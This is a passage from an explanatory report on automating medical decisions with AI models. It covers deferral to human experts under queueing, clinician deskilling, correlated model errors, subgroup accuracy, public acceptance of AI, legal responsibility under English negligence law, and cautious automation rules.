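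Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky allowed for this effect in their fact-checking experiment. They predicted people's accuracy on deferred statements from the share of those statements that was true, and they told participants that share. Their predictions for all five arrangements were within 1.6 percentage points of actual accuracy. A clinic could likewise tell its radiologists how common cancer is on their new list, but that may not be enough, because several of Wolfe and colleagues' attempts to make people adjust failed. Brief retraining on images with many targets, with feedback on every answer, did work.

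### Time saved and time spent waiting

Advice alone may not save time, since the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment took about 4% longer with it. Automation does free time, and the Córdoba results suggest that this time is best used on higher-risk cases. But if the system defers more cases than people can handle, a queue forms.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out how a queue should change the decision to defer. A language model answers questions one at a time, and the system either accepts each answer or sends the question to a queue for human experts. An earlier version of the comparison rule gave each deferred case a fixed cost, c. Here the cost also includes the delay that the case causes for everything behind it:

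The model should defer if the expected cost of its error is greater than the cost of a review plus the cost of the extra waiting.

In their main simulations, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. One question arrives per round, and the experts have a 35% chance of finishing a review in that time, so the queue would fill up if the system deferred more than 35% of the questions. With these penalties, the system should defer the last question to arrive if the model's chance of error is above 31% when the queue is empty, or above 65% when four questions are already waiting. If more questions are on the way, the threshold should be higher even when the queue is empty, because those questions may have to wait too.

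The simulations used small language models on mathematics and medical exam questions. When experts could not keep up, methods that accounted for the queue generally did much better than those that ignored it. They had no such advantage when every review was finished before the next question arrived. Deferring to experts also provided the only evidence of how often the model was right, so the system had to defer more at the start, when it had the least evidence, and this made the queue longer.

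Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always correct and that a long queue affects only waiting. But doctors might hurry when cases pile up, and then their expected error, H(x), would rise when the clinic was busiest. A clinic can use its own records to check whether doctors make more errors on similar cases when more cases are waiting. It would need to separate the effect of the queue from that of tiredness, since queues may also be longest at the end of the day.

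### Lost practice

People who rely on a model for long enough may become worse at doing the task without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced software for spotting polyps. After that, the date of each examination determined whether doctors used the software.

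The team compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

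Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the design cannot show that the software was the cause. There was no comparison group of doctors working without it, so anything else that changed over the winter could have contributed. The patients may have differed in ways that the team's adjustments for age and sex did not capture. The doctors were also busier in the second period, when they did 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with the software, and doctors find fewer adenomas when they hurry. The team did not re-examine patients to count missed growths, and three months is too short to show whether the doctors recovered or got worse.

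The doctors in Poland still performed every colonoscopy themselves. If some cases were fully automated, doctors would get no practice on them, and the loss of skill could be larger. It would matter most when the software failed and doctors had to take those cases back. It could also affect deferred cases, if doctors learn to recognise disease partly by seeing many healthy patients. Updating H(x) would not prevent this, because the comparison rule would automate more cases as the doctors' error rose, leaving them with even less practice. To measure the effect properly, a trial would have to randomly assign some doctors to keep working without the model, then test both groups on the same cases without it.

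## Whether a lower expected error is enough

A clinic that has measured both errors well still has to decide whether the model's lower expected error justifies leaving people out of a decision.

### The case for relying on the rule alone

At the error rates in the 100-case example, a programme with 100,000 cases a year would make 4,000 errors if people decided every case and 2,400 if the model decided the easy ones. The 1,600 avoidable errors count against leaving every case to people, because a missed cancer does the same damage whether a person or the model missed it.

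Patients also have a personal reason to accept the rule, because automation lowers the chance of a wrong decision from 3% to 1% for patients with easy cases and leaves it unchanged for those with hard ones. As far as the recorded information shows, the rule doesn't make any patient less safe for another's benefit.

Defenders of the rule can answer many objections by adjusting how it weights errors. If machine errors are harder to correct, for example, they can raise λ. Anyone who still objects once the weights are right has to name a harm that the weights leave out. Such harms can exist because the rule adds up weighted errors case by case and ignores how errors are spread across cases.

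### Mistakes that repeat

Suppose a programme has 10,000 cases a year, and its human readers and a model each err on 1% of cases on average. The readers' mistakes are independent of each other. The model errs on 0.5% of cases in 19 years out of 20, but in the other year a fault, perhaps triggered by a new scanner, raises its error rate to 10.5%.

| | Human readers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per year | 100 | 100 |
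| Errors in a typical year | 100 | 50 |
| Errors in the worst year of 20 | About 120 | About 1,050 |

Even a weak link between errors can make the yearly total vary widely. If n is the number of cases, p the chance of an error and ρ the correlation between errors on any two cases, then:

> standard deviation of yearly errors = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

If the errors were uncorrelated, the standard deviation would be about 10 errors. A correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 100. The model's errors in the example have a correlation of about 0.05, which raises it to about 220. Human errors are correlated too, since readers share training and guidelines, but a hundred readers are unlikely to start making the same new mistake on the same day.

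Even with the model's bad year, the model and the readers each make about 2,000 errors over 20 years, so the total harm is equal if every error does the same harm. The model is worse only if harm grows faster than the number of errors, perhaps because the clinic cannot retest and treat so many people at once. For example, if every error after the 200th in a year does double the harm, the model's average rises to the equivalent of about 143 errors a year, while the readers' stays at 100.

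Repeated mistakes can also be easier to find and stop. If the clinic notices the fault after a month and gives all cases back to the readers, the bad year has about 180 errors instead of 1,050, and the model's long-run average falls to about 56 a year. A clinic could notice a jump in false alarms that quickly, but not a rise in missed cancers.

Rare faults also affect the estimate of M(x). Five years of records would have a 77% chance of containing no faulty year. The model's error would then appear to be 0.5%, half its true average, and adding more cases from the same five years would not correct the estimate.

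A model can also repeat a mistake on the same patient. Suppose a slow-growing cancer is visible at two screens in a row, and human readers and the model each miss 20% of such cancers at a single screen. If a different reader checks each screen and their misses are independent, 4% of these cancers are missed both times. A model that misses a cancer because of its shape may miss it again, so up to 20% could be missed both times. The programme could reduce this risk by having a human read a woman's images if the model alone cleared her last time. The same problem can arise when a patient seeks a second opinion from a hospital that uses the same model.

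### Groups with higher error

A model with a lower average error than the human can still have a higher error for some patients. Suppose 90% of patients belong to group A and 10% to group B.

| Who decides | Error in group A | Error in group B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4% | 5% | 4.1% |
| Model | 2% | 7% | 2.5% |
| Model for A, human for B | 2% | 5% | 2.3% |

Automating everything would cut the overall error by more than a third but raise group B's error from 5% to 7%. Automating only the groups where the model's expected error is lower avoids this increase and also gives the lowest overall error. The case-by-case rule already compares errors within each group if x includes the patient's group, so the objection applies mainly when the clinic lacks that information or has too few cases from the group.

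Comparing within groups takes far more data. The clinic needs about 2,200 group B cases with both a human and a model decision to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. This estimate uses the formula for random reviews from the section on missing outcomes and assumes independent errors. A random sample would need about 22,000 patients to include that many group B cases, or about 220,000 if group B were 1% of patients. The clinic can reduce the total by reviewing a larger share of cases from small groups.

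Checking many groups also produces false findings. If the human and the model were equally accurate in ten separate groups, there would be a 40% chance of a statistically significant difference in at least one. Pooling the groups makes these false findings less likely but can hide the difference the clinic is looking for.

Comparing the model's error with the human's within each group does not require the model to be equally accurate for everyone. If its error were 2% in group A and 4% in group B, automation would reduce error in both groups but widen the gap between them from one percentage point to two. A clinic that refused to automate because of the wider gap would leave both groups with higher error.

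The public seems to want a test of this kind. The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body set up by the medicines regulator (the MHRA), published its recommendations in September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) lists principles from the public research behind them, one of which is that AI should not lead to worse care for any group.

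The deferral system can itself change human error more in some cases than in others. Pesenti and colleagues studied this across types of answer, not groups of people. In one test on chest X-rays, the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. Three methods were set to defer about 10% of all cases, but they deferred 38% to 48% of the cases in the rarer class.

The full results of their galaxy experiment show how much such a lopsided mix can matter. Each participant classified 150 pictures as smooth or not smooth. All the pictures came from the same two pools, so only the mix differed.

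| Share of smooth galaxies | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on all pictures seen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 66% |
| 50% | 72% | 75% |
| 90% | 62% | 65% |

The mix of galaxy types had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy in the study's main model. This is probably because the model weighted the two types equally, and with a lopsided mix people did better on the rare type but worse on the common one. But a clinic's errors depend on the cases its doctors actually get. Weighted by how often each type appeared, accuracy was about ten points lower with a lopsided mix.

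This pattern is the reverse of what Wolfe and colleagues found in visual searches, where people missed rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a balanced mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. When the mix was lopsided, people who switched answers were more likely to be wrong after a longer run. The participants were not experts, received no feedback and did not know the mix, so doctors may react differently. But if a disease is more common in one group of patients, the doctors' error for that group could depend on which other cases the system defers.

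### How much better people want machines to be

Some people would accept automation only if the model were clearly better than a human. In spring 2025, researchers sent a survey to 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. The survey described three tasks and how well a human had performed each one, then asked how many cases an AI system could acceptably miss or refer unnecessarily. In one task, a nurse had correctly referred 84 of 100 patients whose chest pain was an emergency. Both groups required the AI to be more accurate than the human in all three tasks. According to the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied, so people with strong views may be over-represented.

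Other studies have found that people would accept a lower standard. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* describes workshops with 78 people in the UK, who generally expected AI to perform no worse than a clinician doing the same job, "given enough time in a real-world setting". If this means a clinician who isn't rushed, AI would still have to do better than ordinary care, because hurried clinicians probably make more mistakes.

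MLO's *Factors influencing public confidence in AI-driven healthcare* reports that people in an American study were 32.5% more likely to trust AI that performed at least as well as a medical professional. The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* reports that a clinician's presence raised the likelihood of choosing a visit by 18.4%, but performance mattered more. These patients preferred AI that outperformed general practitioners and at least matched specialists.

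Most people would not follow an AI over a doctor, even if the AI were officially approved. King's College London asked people what should happen if an NHS-approved AI disagreed with a doctor's diagnosis. Of those asked, 55% wanted a second doctor to review the case, and only 7% would follow the AI because it might be more accurate.

Survey respondents can ask for a strict rule without facing its consequences, which fall on patients. If humans err on 4% of 100,000 cases a year and the model would err on 3%, requiring the model to make half as many errors as humans would block automation and lead to 1,000 more errors a year than using the model. People might accept a smaller margin if they knew this.

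Public opinion can still affect the number of errors, because people may avoid a service they distrust. If automation found 5% more of the cancers among women who attend screening, a 5% fall in attendance would cancel the gain. Letting people opt out could prevent some of that loss while keeping automation for everyone else. In the King's College London survey, between 58% and 63% of people wanted advance notice and the right to opt out, depending on how the NHS used the AI. The programme would have to keep enough human readers for those who opted out.

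### Who is responsible

Some people object to leaving a model in charge, however low its error, because it cannot answer to a patient for a mistake. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that English negligence law does not oblige a doctor to use a model or follow its advice just because the model is statistically superior.

English courts ask whether a doctor followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, a test from the 1957 case *Bolam*. The 1997 case *Bolitho* added that the practice must have a logical basis. Berz argues that the law judges what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on, which a model's better average performance does not establish. The model may be less reliable in a real clinic than in tests, especially for unusual patients, and the doctor may be unable to tell how it reached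 its answer.

On this view, a duty arises only once an institution has validated and endorsed the model and doctors have enough information to judge it. They need evidence about the model before the clinic adopts it and help interpreting each output afterwards. Berz accepts that a doctor could in principle be liable for failing to use a model that would probably have prevented a wrong diagnosis. Courts have already questioned decisions not to use available diagnostic technology.

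The argument concerns doctors who make the final decision, since Berz treats medical AI as an aid, not a replacement. If a model clears a patient alone, as Vara's certified system may do, no doctor interprets the output at that point. The natural candidates for responsibility are then the manufacturer and the organisation that chose the model and its cut-off. A case-by-case comparison on local records would help the organisation defend its choice, because courts following *Bolitho* expect experts to have weighed the risks and benefits of a practice. Berz also argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information it controlled, which gives the organisation a reason to keep those records.

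Adding a doctor who only signs off on the model's decisions would not solve the problem. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* warns that doctors could become little more than a "sense check" on the AI while still being legally accountable for its mistakes.

Berz also argues that if a model is known to be less reliable for a certain group, doctors may have to tell patients in that group. They may not have to if nobody has tested the model on that group. This could discourage clinics from comparing model and human error within each group, as the rule requires, unless regulators mandate the comparison.

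The National Commission recommends sharing responsibility between manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, contracts should state which risk controls the manufacturer and the provider will each maintain, and patients should have access to redress if their care falls below a reasonable standard. The Commission also wants the MHRA to authorise new models in stages, much as learner drivers are licensed. A model would first be used under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation if it performed well, with monitoring throughout its use. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026).

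The commissioners had earlier considered a paper that proposed regulating AI agents more or less strictly depending on how independently they act. The commissioners welcomed the idea but asked for work on other factors that might matter, according to a June news report summarised by Patient Safety Learning (2026).

The Commission's evidence from more than 12,000 people showed broad support for AI in healthcare, provided there was meaningful human oversight. If meaningful oversight requires a person to approve every decision, the comparison rule cannot be used. It could instead mean that people check random samples, watch error rates and can switch the model off. The Commission's deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, said patients want AI that "supports rather than replaces clinicians", which suggests that many would not be satisfied with the second kind of oversight.

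### Margins, upper bounds and caps

An organisation that accepts some of these objections can make the rule more cautious in several ways:

- **A required margin.** Automate only if M(x) + δ < H(x), where δ is the smallest improvement worth having.
- **An upper bound.** Automate only if the highest model error compatible with the test results, at 95% confidence, is below H(x).
- **A cap on severe errors.** Automate only if M(x) < H(x) and the model's rate of severe errors is also below a fixed limit.

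The table applies each version to three kinds of case on which the human's error is 5%. The margin is 1.5 percentage points and the cap is 0.2%.

| Model's errors in testing | Severe errors among them | Margin | Upper bound | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 100 | 0 | Automate | Defer | Automate |
| 400 of 10,000 | 10 | Defer | Automate | Automate |
| 50 of 5,000 | 20 | Automate | Automate | Defer |

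In the first row, the model's true error could be as high as 8.5%, and only the upper-bound version of the rule accounts for the small test. In the second row, the model is almost certainly better, and the margin adds one error per 100 cases. In the third row, the model makes a fifth as many errors as the human, but 0.4% of its decisions are severe errors.

An upper bound suits uncertainty that more data can remove. It uses only past results, so it does not protect against a fault that has not yet occurred. A margin can cover such faults, but its size is largely guesswork unless someone can estimate how common and how bad they are. In the example of the faulty year, the estimate of the model's error was half a percentage point too low, so a margin of half a point would correct this on average.

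If the organisation has weighted errors correctly, M(x) and H(x) already reflect the severe ones, and a cap is unnecessary. A cap is more useful when people disagree on the weights but agree that certain mistakes must stay rare. The organisation should set it relative to human performance. If the model makes severe errors on 0.3% of cases and people do so on 0.5%, a fixed cap of 0.2% sends the cases to people and increases the number of severe errors. By the rule of three, showing that the model's severe error rate is below 0.2% takes about 1,500 cases without a severe error, so the 100 cases in the first row are far too few.

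Upper bounds can also delay the benefits of automation for small groups. Suppose the model's error is 3% and the human's is 5% for every patient. If the model makes 60 errors in 2,000 cases from a large group, the upper bound is about 3.8%, so the clinic automates. A small group with 6 errors in 200 cases has an upper bound of about 6.4%, so its patients still get the less accurate human decisions. The clinic would need about 500 cases from the small group to bring the bound below 5%. It could collect them during the supervised stage that the National Commission proposes, if doctors decided each case before seeing the model's answer.
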